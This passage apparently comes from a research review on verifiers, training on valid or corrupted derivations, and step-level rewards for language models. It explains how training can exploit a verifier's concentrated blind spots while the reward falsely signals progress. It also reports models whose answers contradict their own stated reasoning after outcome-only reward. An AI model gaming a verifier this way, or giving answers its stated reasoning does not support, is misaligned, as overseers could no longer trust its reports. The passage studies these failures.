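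More structure makes the problem much easier. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms and each candidate verifier allows a different subset. That gives about a million candidates, but each correct derivation shows that all the axioms it uses are allowed. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that derivations come from a fixed source. They can arrive in any order, perhaps in response to the verifier's earlier decisions, and the verifier learns after each judgement whether it was right. With a million candidates, a verifier that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most about 20 mistakes. One that must never accept a faulty step may make 999,999, all of them rejections of valid steps. This happens, for example, if each candidate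 rejects a different single step, because the verifier must reject each step until it learns that the step is valid. In the same example, a verifier that may accept one faulty step can accept everything until it makes that mistake, which identifies the right candidate.

They also show how a good verifier can help a weak model. If a model has a 50% chance of writing each next step correctly, it completes a 20-step derivation about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, the model needs to write about 40 steps in total. This assumes the model can always continue from a correct beginning. With an imperfect verifier, the rate of wrong derivations depends mainly on how often the verifier accepts wrong steps.

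### What an imperfect verifier does to training

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 attempts are right, it accepts 270 right answers and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so 88.5% of the answers it accepts are right. If the questions are harder and only 20 of the 1,000 attempts are right, it accepts 18 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only about 27% of the answers it accepts are right.

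The verifier is the same in both cases, and with it most accepted answers are wrong whenever fewer than about 5.3% of attempts are right. For 99% of accepted answers to be right on the harder questions, the verifier could accept only about one in 5,400 wrong answers. The β − s bound on accuracy across all the model's answers still holds, since the verifier accepts 6.7% of attempts and 6.7% − 5% = 1.7%, which is below the true accuracy of 2%. The bound does not cover accuracy among accepted answers alone.

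Training makes the pattern of the verifier's mistakes matter as much as their number. Suppose a developer keeps the accepted answers, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process. At first, 2% of the model's answers are right. In one case, the verifier has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer. In the other, it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 5% of the model's initial wrong answers, and rejects all others. If the model imitates perfectly, its accuracy changes as follows.

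| Rounds of training | Right answers, mistakes spread evenly | Right answers, mistakes concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 86.9% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 12.5% |

Both verifiers would have the same error rates if tested on the original model's answers. When a verifier's mistakes are spread evenly, a right answer is 18 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so every round of training helps. When the mistakes are concentrated, the first round removes the wrong answers that the verifier can detect. The remaining wrong answers always pass, while right answers pass only 90% of the time, so further training favours the wrong ones. By round ten the verifier accepts almost 99% of the model's answers, and a developer who watches only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

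Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it rewards any answer the verifier accepts. Unlike an average error of 5% on a test set, a worst-case soundness error of 5% would rule out the case where the verifier's errors are concentrated on particular wrong answers, because the limit applies to every wrong answer separately.

### Questions with no specified right answer

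The definition of a Self-Proving model begins with F, which specifies the right answer to every question. Someone must then write a verifier for F and prove it sound. Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each task, and their theorems cover each model only on its own task.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends interactive proofs to tasks that depend on human judgement. It treats the judgement as an oracle, a black box that a program can query but not inspect. The program might ask people about thousands of passages in a document, and the verifier must confirm the result with far fewer questions. Earlier work showed that no method can do this for every program. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier may have to check them all.

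Chen and colleagues' methods work when the program is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check just a sample of the answers. If 1% of them were false, 500 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing every false one. Chen and colleagues argue that judgements are error-prone, so a sensible procedure should tolerate a few mistakes. But their opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so a single bad passage changes the result. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which protects against one person's slip, but the result still depends on every passage.

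The proof also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If all the lawyers misread a clause in the same way, the verifier can rightly accept that the contract meets their standard even though the clause is defective. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory also assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A human verifier may get tired and skip steps, and nobody has proved a bound on the soundness error of a reader who accepts an argument because it seems convincing.

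## Experiments on training data: valid and corrupted derivations

The simplest use of checkable derivations is to train a model to imitate them. If the model then does better on new questions, the derivations helped. To find out whether they helped because they were valid, researchers also have to train a model on deliberately corrupted derivations, and few studies have done this.

### Synthetic proofs

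Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, argued that models reason poorly partly because people seldom write out strict deductions. They built a generator of such deductions, called Formal Logic Deduction (FLD). It constructs proofs from the axioms of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", because every other valid rule follows from these axioms in several steps. It then adds irrelevant facts and fills in the formulas with random content, producing sentences like "If the hamburger runs, then Peter answers." Knowledge of the world doesn't help with such sentences, so a model has to follow the rules. Sometimes the generator leaves out a fact that the proof needs, which makes "unknown" the right answer.

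They trained T5, a language model from 2019, to write these proofs one step at a time. The trained model then did better than untrained and differently trained versions on other synthetic corpora and on problems written by people.

In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to much larger models, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The new corpus had about 50 rules, a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, and misleading facts that closely resembled the needed ones. The researchers trained each model once on 100,000 examples and called this Additional Logic Training. On 31 sets of test questions, the larger model's average scores changed as follows.

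| Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Code | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Other, largely knowledge | 67.7% | 68.5% |

The smaller model's overall average rose from 47.9% to 52.0%. Some of the improvement came from rejecting unsupported conclusions. In one test question, Rhett is lazy and not modest, Vivian is confused, and anyone who is modest or not confused is not eager. The original 70-billion-parameter model concluded that Rhett is confused, while the trained model correctly answered that this does not follow. Models seem to learn this from misleading facts in the corpus. When Morishita and colleagues left those facts out, the smaller model's logic score fell from 52.2% to 49.9%, the largest drop from removing any single feature.

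They also trained the 70-billion-parameter model on older corpora. It averaged 64.2% after training on FLD, almost the same as the 64.4% from the new corpus. Training on a corpus with only two rules and at most 100 words raised its average from 60.0% to just 60.4%. All these corpora contain valid proofs, so validity cannot explain the differences in score, which more likely come from how varied the corpora are.

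In *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, Marchiafava, Sen and Moua found almost no benefit. They used an automated prover to write 10,000 proofs by contradiction about formulas with four letters, translated the proofs into English, and fine-tuned two versions of the model Qwen2 on them. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.5 to 2 points lower on all four tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter version gained about a point on a coding test but fell from 43.3% to 22.4% on school arithmetic.

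Marchiafava and colleagues note that many of the test questions need first-order logic, which is more expressive than the propositional logic in their proofs. This could explain why the models did not improve, but not why one lost half its arithmetic score. Forgetting is a plausible cause of that loss. Morishita and colleagues used a training method that penalises large changes to the original weights, and without it their models did worse after training than before. Removing any one feature of their corpus still left the smaller model at least 2.7 points above its original average. Marchiafava and colleagues used a standard optimiser, although they trained only a small set of added weights, which usually limits forgetting. They also discarded every case where the conclusion did not follow, so their models were never trained to reject a conclusion.

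Researchers have hardly tried training models on the largest of these corpora, *FOL-TRACES* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2025). It contains 7.4 million examples in which a program simplifies a random logical formula step by step. For example, one step turns "it is not the case that it is sunny or breezy" into "it is not sunny and it is not breezy". Lee and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model from scratch and asked it whether formulas were true or false. It correctly judged 76% of unseen formulas in the simplest group and 92% in the most complex. A model that worked through each formula should find complex ones harder, so this one may have learned a statistical regularity. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the training helps with other tasks, and they warn that training on text so unlike ordinary writing may transfer poorly.

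### Records of failing programs

Program analysis is another source of derivations. Suppose a program reads a number x and, if x is above 9, writes to entry x of a list whose entries are numbered 0 to 9. A test with x = 4 doesn't reveal the bug. Symbolic execution leaves x unknown, follows both branches, and records that any x above 9 causes a write outside the list.

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such records. They first tested 14 existing models on 500 questions about whether a C program has a given property, such as always finishing. Half the programs violated the property. All the models were better at confirming the property than at detecting violations, and four missed more than half of the violations.

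One of the programs subtracts 2 from a whole number until it reaches zero. If the number is odd, it eventually reaches 1, and subtracting 2 then wraps it around to the largest value the computer can store. That value is also odd, so the program never stops. Mistral Large 3 identified this wraparound but still concluded that the number must eventually reach zero. In about 27% of missed violations across all models, the model identified the problem and then gave a reason to dismiss it.

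For training, Bayer and colleagues ran a symbolic execution tool on about a million C files and obtained 34,495 usable traces. In 3,208 of these, the tool proved that an error occurs on every possible input. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on different selections of these traces.

| Training text | Reasons before answering | Violations detected | Properties confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
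| None | no | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| None | yes | 48.0% | 85.4% |
| C files alone | no | 40.2% | 87.4% |
| All 34,495 traces | no | 39.9% | 83.8% |
| 3,208 error traces | no | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| 3,208 error traces | yes | 67.3% | 78.0% |

The reported gain of 17.9 points is a rise from 49.4% to 67.3%. When the trained model answers without reasoning, it gains 7.3 points on violations but loses 10.7 on sound programs, which suggests that the main change is that it reports errors more often. With reasoning, it gains more on violations than it loses on sound programs. Bayer and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to responses that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, which they counted as wrong. Among responses with a verdict, the trained model detected 77.1% of violations and confirmed 90.8% of properties, compared with 50.8% and 91.2% for the original. This is good evidence of a real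 improvement, although the comparison leaves out 13.4% of the questions, which may be the harder ones.

The improvement extended to errors that the tool does not look for. Detection of data races, in which parts of a program interfere with each other's use of memory, rose from 45% for the original model to 69% for the trained one when both reasoned first. But training on the full set of traces made the model worse, even though those traces were also genuine output of the tool. Format also mattered. When Bayer and colleagues removed the web-page markup from the error traces, the reasoning model detected only 33.2% of violations and gave no verdict in 45% of its responses. None of these comparisons used false traces, so they show that it helps to select and present traces well, but not how much it matters that the traces are true.

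### Derivations that a solver accepts

In law or medicine, no program can generate the derivations, but a tool can try to check what a model writes. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes one. A language model translates each step into logic, and an SMT solver tests whether the step follows from earlier ones. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense, and the solver tests the step again.

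One derivation infers from Charlie's birth in 2005 that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This follows once the tool adds the premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their year of birth. "Charlie is at most 15" would not follow, because the premises allow Charlie to be 18. The solver is exact, but a language model produces the translation and the added premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that either may be wrong, and that the tool therefore proves only that the translated steps follow from the premises it found.

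They ran the tool on derivations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It accepted 45% of them on logic puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law questions. In all three subjects, accepted derivations led to right answers more often than derivations in general did (94% against 76% in logic, 84% against 81% in biomedicine, and 87% against 80% in law).

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Claude's derivations, chosen either at random or from those the tool had accepted. Their fine-tuning results cover logic and biomedicine but not law.

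| Training | Logic: right answers | Logic: accepted derivations | Biomedicine: right answers | Biomedicine: accepted derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 21.8% | 77.4% | 22.8% |
| Random derivations | 47.3% | 24.6% | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| Accepted derivations | 51.1% | 23.2% | 79.7% | 22.9% |
| Accepted derivations, then preference training | 51.8% | 27.8% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

Imitating accepted derivations improved the model's answers more than imitating random ones, but did not make its own derivations more likely to be accepted. Feng and colleagues attribute the better answers to accepted derivations ending in right answers more often. The size of the gains fits this explanation. Choosing accepted derivations over random ones added 3.8 points in logic, where acceptance is a strong sign of a right answer, and 1.2 points in biomedicine, where it is a weak one. Isolating the effect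 of validity would require comparing accepted derivations with rejected ones that also end in right answers.

Preference training, which makes an accepted derivation more probable relative to a rejected one for the same question, did raise the acceptance rate. A model may need examples of bad derivations to learn not to write them.

### Swapping traces between mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on deliberately irrelevant derivations. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, and each derivation logged the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm.

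A\* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. Each cell's total is the number of steps from the start plus the fewest steps that could remain if there were no walls. A\* picks the cell with the lowest total, moves it to a closed list, and puts its free neighbours on the open list. It repeats this until it moves the goal to the closed list. In the log, "create 1 0 c1 c2" means the cell at (1, 0) has joined the open list, one step from the start and at least two from the goal.

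A program can replay such a log and find the first step that breaks a rule, such as closing a cell that was never added to the open list. It also checks that the final path matches the one the search found.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For the control, they shuffled the logs among the mazes, so that each example contained a maze, a correct log of a search through another maze, and the right path for the first maze. They made one training set from mazes without loops and another by placing walls at random, then tested each model on several kinds of maze. The table gives the share of paths that were legal and reached the goal.

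| Training mazes | Training derivations | Mazes without loops | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | correct logs | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | swapped logs | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | correct logs | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
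| Random walls | swapped logs | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, yet they did about as well as models trained on correct logs, and often much better. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-wall experiment with different starting weights, the models trained on swapped logs again did better on every kind of maze.

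In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, swapping some of the logs lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Perhaps a model can learn to disregard the content of logs that are always irrelevant but is misled by logs that are only sometimes relevant.

Even training on correct logs didn't guarantee that a model would write valid ones. When the model trained on mazes without loops found a correct path through a maze of the same kind, its log was valid 97.7% of the time. In a separate test, a model trained on logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens found a path in only 16.2% of mazes that needed logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 51.8% of those paths came with a valid log. Log length was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty, because it increased with the number of steps A\* needed on familiar mazes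 but not on mazes with random walls.

### Scrambling the steps of school problems

Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati and Palod from the maze study, ran a similar control on their synthetic school problems. The problems use arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so the manatee's 39 organs count as 16. A trace is valid if it passes four checks.

- Each step uses only names that earlier steps have defined.
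- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes for it.
- The arithmetic is right.
- The last step defines the quantity that the question asks for.

The checks can miss errors because they don't test which operation combines the quantities. On the hardest problems, 109 of the 1,735 traces that passed came with a wrong answer.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. In some training sets they swapped traces between problems. In others they shuffled all the words and symbols in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact. The table shows the share of right answers.

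| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

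A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. Training on the swapped traces therefore gave almost no benefit on problems longer than those in training. The model scored 82% on familiar problems partly because most of them are short. It correctly answered nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. Overall, it did worse than the model trained without traces.

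Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not measurably lower the score. The score was slightly higher, at 60.1%, but two runs with valid traces differed by about ten points on the hardest problems, so the increase is within the noise. Scrambling 30% lowered the score by far more than this noise. One possible reason for the difference is that a trace starts with the simplest quantities, which the model can easily take from the problem again, while scrambling more sentences also destroys results that took several steps to reach. The models also learned to write the scrambled opening, so none of their traces passed the checks.

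On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 right answers (31.6%) from the model trained on valid traces had invalid traces. Of these traces, 352 were too garbled to parse, 14 misused names, and the other 384 looked correct on their own but did not fit the problem. In 234 of those 384, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value, and in 119 a later step cancelled a wrong value by multiplying it by zero. Arithmetic modulo 23 makes both accidents common, so the share of right answers with invalid traces would probably be lower with ordinary numbers. Doubling the number of training steps only reduced that share from about 32% to 29%.

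The traces also reflected less planning than they appeared to. The training traces contained only the quantities that a question needed, so the model's tendency to compute only those quantities was weaker evidence of planning than Ye and colleagues, who created these problems, had taken it to be. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, 40% of its traces on problems with 15 operations had no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% after training on standard traces. They also kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity. The model trained on standard traces then sometimes went on to compute results that only the original question had needed.

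### Why the two studies disagree

Training on irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on familiar mazes but lowered it from 88% to 82% on familiar school problems. On unfamiliar mazes, it often led to higher accuracy than training on correct traces, but on longer school problems, accuracy was little better than answering zero every time would give.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because the problems were unfamiliar in different ways. The new mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, while the harder school problems needed more operations, each depending on earlier results. A model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it has to write down intermediate results to get through a long chain, and results from another problem don't help with this. The maze study's test with longer searches could have settled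 this, but Valmeekam and colleagues ran it only on a model trained with correct logs.

The form of the task may also matter. A maze log runs to thousands of tokens, which gives the model room for computation that the text does not express. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens replaced written reasoning with little loss on a task whose parts a model can work on simultaneously. Filler did not replace reasoning that must proceed step by step. A path through a maze is also a long answer, so a model can work out some of it while writing it, whereas the school problems end in a single number.

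### From small models to large ones

A model trained from scratch on one synthetic task has no other source of knowledge, and a program can check everything it writes. Experiments on such models can therefore show that training on perfect derivations does not guarantee valid output, and that training on invalid ones can still help. But they can't show how often either happens in a large pretrained model, which has already learned from much human argument and may treat an irrelevant derivation differently.

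The maze study includes a small test of this. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the search logs written in English. On mazes with long corridors, the model reached 99.3% after training on correct logs, 76.6% with swapped logs and 78.2% with no logs. Correct logs did better than swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and swapped logs did worse than no logs on four. On the cave-like mazes, training without logs worked best.

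Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, because training on swapped logs still raised accuracy on mazes without loops far above the model's 1.3% before this training. But training on paths alone did the same, so the swapped logs seem to have added nothing. For this pretrained model, valid derivations were clearly better than irrelevant ones. The researchers call the results preliminary and note that the model may already have been trained on mazes.

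Evidence from question answering gives less support to the idea that valid derivations matter. Puduppully and colleagues cite experiments by Bhambri and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned pretrained models on right answers paired with either correct or incorrect derivations. Correct derivations led to right answers on only 28% of test problems, and training on incorrect ones did not necessarily reduce accuracy.

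Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that enforcing meaningful traces is unnecessary if the goal is performance, though they accept that people can sometimes interpret what traces mean. Puduppully and colleagues are more cautious, saying that results from their small models do not justify direct conclusions about the most advanced systems, and that an invalid trace does not prove the model did no useful reasoning internally.

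## Experiments on rewards: paying for valid steps or for right answers

Reinforcement learning works on derivations that the model writes itself, so it might correct the faults left by imitation. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by training their maze models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes. The table shows how each model did on the kind of maze it had already learned.

| Training mazes | Training logs | Correct paths before GRPO | Correct paths after | Valid logs among correct paths before | Valid logs after |
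|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy rose every time, but the models trained on swapped logs still never wrote a valid log, and one of the other two models became much worse at writing them. The share of all mazes for which that model produced both a correct path and a valid log fell from 45.6% to 38.7%, so it had stopped writing valid logs for some mazes where it used to. Learning to solve more mazes with faulty logs would not, by itself, have lowered this share.

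The model trained on correct logs of mazes without loops kept producing valid logs, perhaps because nearly all its successful attempts already had them, which left GRPO few invalid logs to reinforce. An outcome reward doesn't depend on the log, so validity can rise or fall during training.

### Chess moves that contradict their own analysis

Chess reasoning written in ordinary sentences can be checked, because an engine can evaluate each claim about a position. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 synthetic analyses. Each analysis describes three moves, including what each one captures, how play would probably continue and the player's chance of winning, among other things. It then picks the move with the best chance. The claims always appear in the same form, so a program can extract them and compare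 them with the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

The researchers then continued the training with GRPO in two ways. The first rewarded only the format and the chosen move. A small network scored the move by estimating the chance of winning after it. The second, which they call verifiable process supervision (VPS), added a reward for accurate claims and gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often.

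| Model | Training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated chance of winning (0 to 1) | Chosen move is the one the model rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then outcome reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then VPS | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then outcome reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
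| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then VPS | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

With only an outcome reward, the second model played much better but usually didn't choose the move its own analysis rated best. Its stated chances of winning were also less accurate than a constant estimate of 50%, which could never be off by more than 0.5.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in school arithmetic with a much smaller model. The outcome reward raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the conclusion of the model's own derivation fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. So at least 13.9% of all answers were right but didn't match the derivation. VPS reached 76.3% accuracy, and 88.9% of its answers matched.

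These comparisons are fair in that both kinds of reinforcement learning began from the same fine-tuned model. However, VPS rewards much the same things that the reasoning tests measure, so the improvement in those scores is unsurprising. The more informative result is that accuracy hardly changed. Truer claims about a position did not lead to better moves, which suggests that the models chose their moves largely without relying on those claims. The arithmetic check is also narrow, because it tests whether each calculation is correct but not whether it uses the right quantities.

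### PROOF-R1: a solver for every step

Logic problems allow a stricter check, because a solver can test whether a step follows from its stated premises. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method called PROOF-R1 on this test. The model first reasons freely, then writes a list of formal steps, each with its premises, its conclusion and the rule of logic that connects them.

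Take a problem like the one they use as an illustration:

1. Every manager has access.
2. Every engineer has access.
3. Alex is not a manager.
4. Alex is an engineer.

Suppose the model concludes from premises 1 and 3 that Alex does not have access. This is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which treats one sufficient condition as if it were the only one. The solver receives premises 1 and 3 together with the negated conclusion, "Alex has access". People who are not managers may also have access, so all three statements can be true together and the solver rejects the step. If the model instead concludes from premises 2 and 4 that Alex has access, the solver receives those premises together with "Alex does not have access". These cannot all be true, so the conclusion follows.

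Only accepted conclusions can support later steps. Suppose a fifth premise states that nobody without access can open the archive, and the model, having concluded by a fallacy that Alex lacks access, infers that Alex cannot open it. The new inference would be fine if Alex lacked access, but it fails because it relies on a rejected conclusion.

Each step then earns one of four rewards.

| Reward | Result of the checks |
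|---|---|
| 0 | The step is malformed |
| 0.1 | The step is well formed, but its conclusion does not follow from accepted premises |
| 0.3 | The conclusion follows, but the step names the wrong rule or makes no progress, for example by repeating a premise |
| 1.0 | The step passes every check |

Some rules are harder to apply than others, so the method subtracts from each step's reward a running average of the rewards for steps that cite the same rule. It keeps this average between 0.3 and 0.7, so a fallacy always scores below it and a fully accepted step always scores above it.

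Credit for the final answer is assigned separately. A program starts at the answer and traces the named premises backwards to find every step the answer depends on. Only these steps receive the usual GRPO advantage for a right or wrong answer, so a true but irrelevant statement about Alex gets none of the credit for a right answer.

The step's own score has three times the weight of the answer's advantage, but an invalid step can still get a positive total. Suppose three of eight attempts reach the right answer, one of them through an invalid step, and the running average is 0.5. That step gets 3 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −1.2 from its own score and +1.29 from the answer, for a total of +0.09. If that attempt is the only correct one, the total is +1.45. A fully accepted step would get +2.79 or +4.15 in these two cases, so training favours valid steps as long as the model sometimes writes them. These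 totals leave out some later adjustments to the advantages.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested models on ProverQA, a set of logic problems generated with a theorem prover. They compared PROOF-R1 with plain GRPO and with PRoSFI, an earlier method that also checks every step but combines the results into one reward for the whole response. They rebuilt PRoSFI because its code was not public. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

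| Training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also pass the rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.3% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| PRoSFI | 59.6% | 62.6% | 15.2% |
| PROOF-R1 | 62.8% | 70.2% | 41.2% |

Before training on these problems, 67.6% of the model's steps followed logically and 18.9% passed the rule check. PROOF-R1 therefore made this model much better at naming the rule it was using, but only slightly better at drawing valid conclusions. PRoSFI improved accuracy almost as much while the share of valid steps fell, so better answers did not depend on better steps here either.

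The stronger Qwen3-8B already answered 96.1% of the problems correctly with GRPO, which left PROOF-R1 little room to improve accuracy. But PROOF-R1 raised the share of steps that follow from 94.2% to 96.6% and the share that pass the rule check from 82.2% to 94.4%. On the hardest problems, training without the solver's checks lowered this model's share of valid steps from 93.6% to 82.5%. Giving every step credit for the answer, whether or not the answer depended on it, left the share of valid steps unchanged but lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 89.6%.

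This is one of the better controlled experiments on step rewards. All the trained models started from the same weights and used the same problems, and the reinforcement-learning runs used the same number of attempts and updates. A hundred updates took 2.73 hours with PROOF-R1 and 2.64 with GRPO. The main weakness is the baseline, because GRPO made the 7-billion-parameter model only 0.2 points more accurate than imitation did. Better settings for GRPO might narrow the gap with PROOF-R1.

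The improvement carried over to two other sets of logic problems. On ProofWriter, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 80.9% to 94.9% and its share of valid steps from 77.1% to 97.6%. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by people, valid steps rose from 64.5% to 82.6%, even though some proofs needed rules that the training problems didn't include. FOLIO accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 90.9%, a difference of three answers across 51 problems with three attempts each. Neither test included a model trained with plain GRPO, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from checking steps.

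### Step rewards when the whole proof is already checked

In Lean, a finished proof passes only if every step is valid, so an outcome reward never goes to a right result reached by a fallacy. Step rewards can still help a model find proofs by marking where a failed attempt went wrong. Kim and Yun (2026) tested step rewards in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, using models that write proofs as a sequence of commands called tactics.

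If a proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average outcome from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually determines what kind of step it is.

If three of eight proofs pass, the first token of a sound tactic in a failed proof gets an advantage of about −1.20, and the first token of a faulty one gets about −1.25, so training discourages both almost equally. Most of the difference from plain GRPO is the extra weight on the choice of tactic.

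The table shows how many problems one of their models, STP-Lean, solved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F consists largely of competition problems, and ProofNet covers undergraduate mathematics.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
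| Outcome reward | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Outcome and step rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

Both kinds of training used the same 10,000 examples, the same number of attempts and the same time limit for Lean, so the comparison is fair. The gains are small, and on ProofNet they disappear at 64 attempts. When Kim and Yun gave sound and faulty tactics the same penalty, the model solved 57.7% and 58.7% of MiniF2F, about the same as before, but did about a point worse on ProofNet. Telling sound steps from faulty ones matters less when the outcome reward already requires a valid proof.

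### Sequent-Prover: models that write their own formulas

In PROOF-R1, the premises are given both as sentences and as formulas. Most questions come only in words, and in *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate the words into formulas too. The model writes a program for the SMT solver Z3, reads the result, corrects the program if necessary and then answers.

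The student model learns by imitation and preference training rather than reinforcement learning. A teacher model attempts each problem several times without seeing the answer. A filter keeps the attempts that reach the right answer and include a solver call that ran, was not trivial and drew on the content of the question. The student imitates these attempts. Preference training then contrasts them with attempts that failed or had only weak support from the solver.

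On 7,254 problems from 37 test sets, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it answered correctly in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. Before this training, the model had already solved 97.0% of the problems at least once in four attempts, so the training mainly made it more consistent. A 27-billion-parameter model had less room to improve, and its share of problems with four right answers rose from 97.7% to 98.6%.

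Accuracy depends heavily on the questions. On 180 held-out problems from six of the test sets, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 86.9% after training. Even with four attempts per problem, the untrained model solved only 84.8% of these problems at least once, and it used more than six times as many tokens as the trained model used in one attempt.

Ganguly and colleagues also varied the training data and tested the results on five harder test sets.

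| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Accuracy per attempt | All four attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 40.7% | 12.6% |
| Attempts with a solver result, without checks for relevance or triviality | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| Attempts that pass all checks | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| The same, then more imitation | 59.1% | 44.0% |
| The same, then preference training | 60.3% | 43.9% |

The methods in the last two rows used equal amounts of computation, and preference training has no clear advantage over more imitation. Training on whole attempts did much better than training on answers alone. This shows that examples of using the solver are valuable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of validity, because the answer-only model saw no derivations. The checks for relevance and triviality, which come closest to testing whether the formulas suit the question, made almost no difference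 to accuracy.

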